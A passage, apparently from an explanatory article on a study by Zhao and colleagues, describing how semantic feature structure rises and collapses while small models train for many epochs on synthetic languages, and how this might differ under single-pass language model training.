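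The other two languages showed the same sequence less clearly. One uses sentence templates in which some word categories are much more common than others, and its features had not fully collapsed by epoch 10,000. In the other, a tree structure determines which word controls the label. Its semantic structure peaked later, and the narrowest models, with 8 or 16 feature dimensions, kept more of it until the end of training.

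Each of these models was trained for thousands of passes over a fixed set of contexts, between 800 and 10,000 depending on the language. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, a case Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. If the order of events is the same there, training would stop while the semantic structure is still in place, long before the limit the theorems describe.
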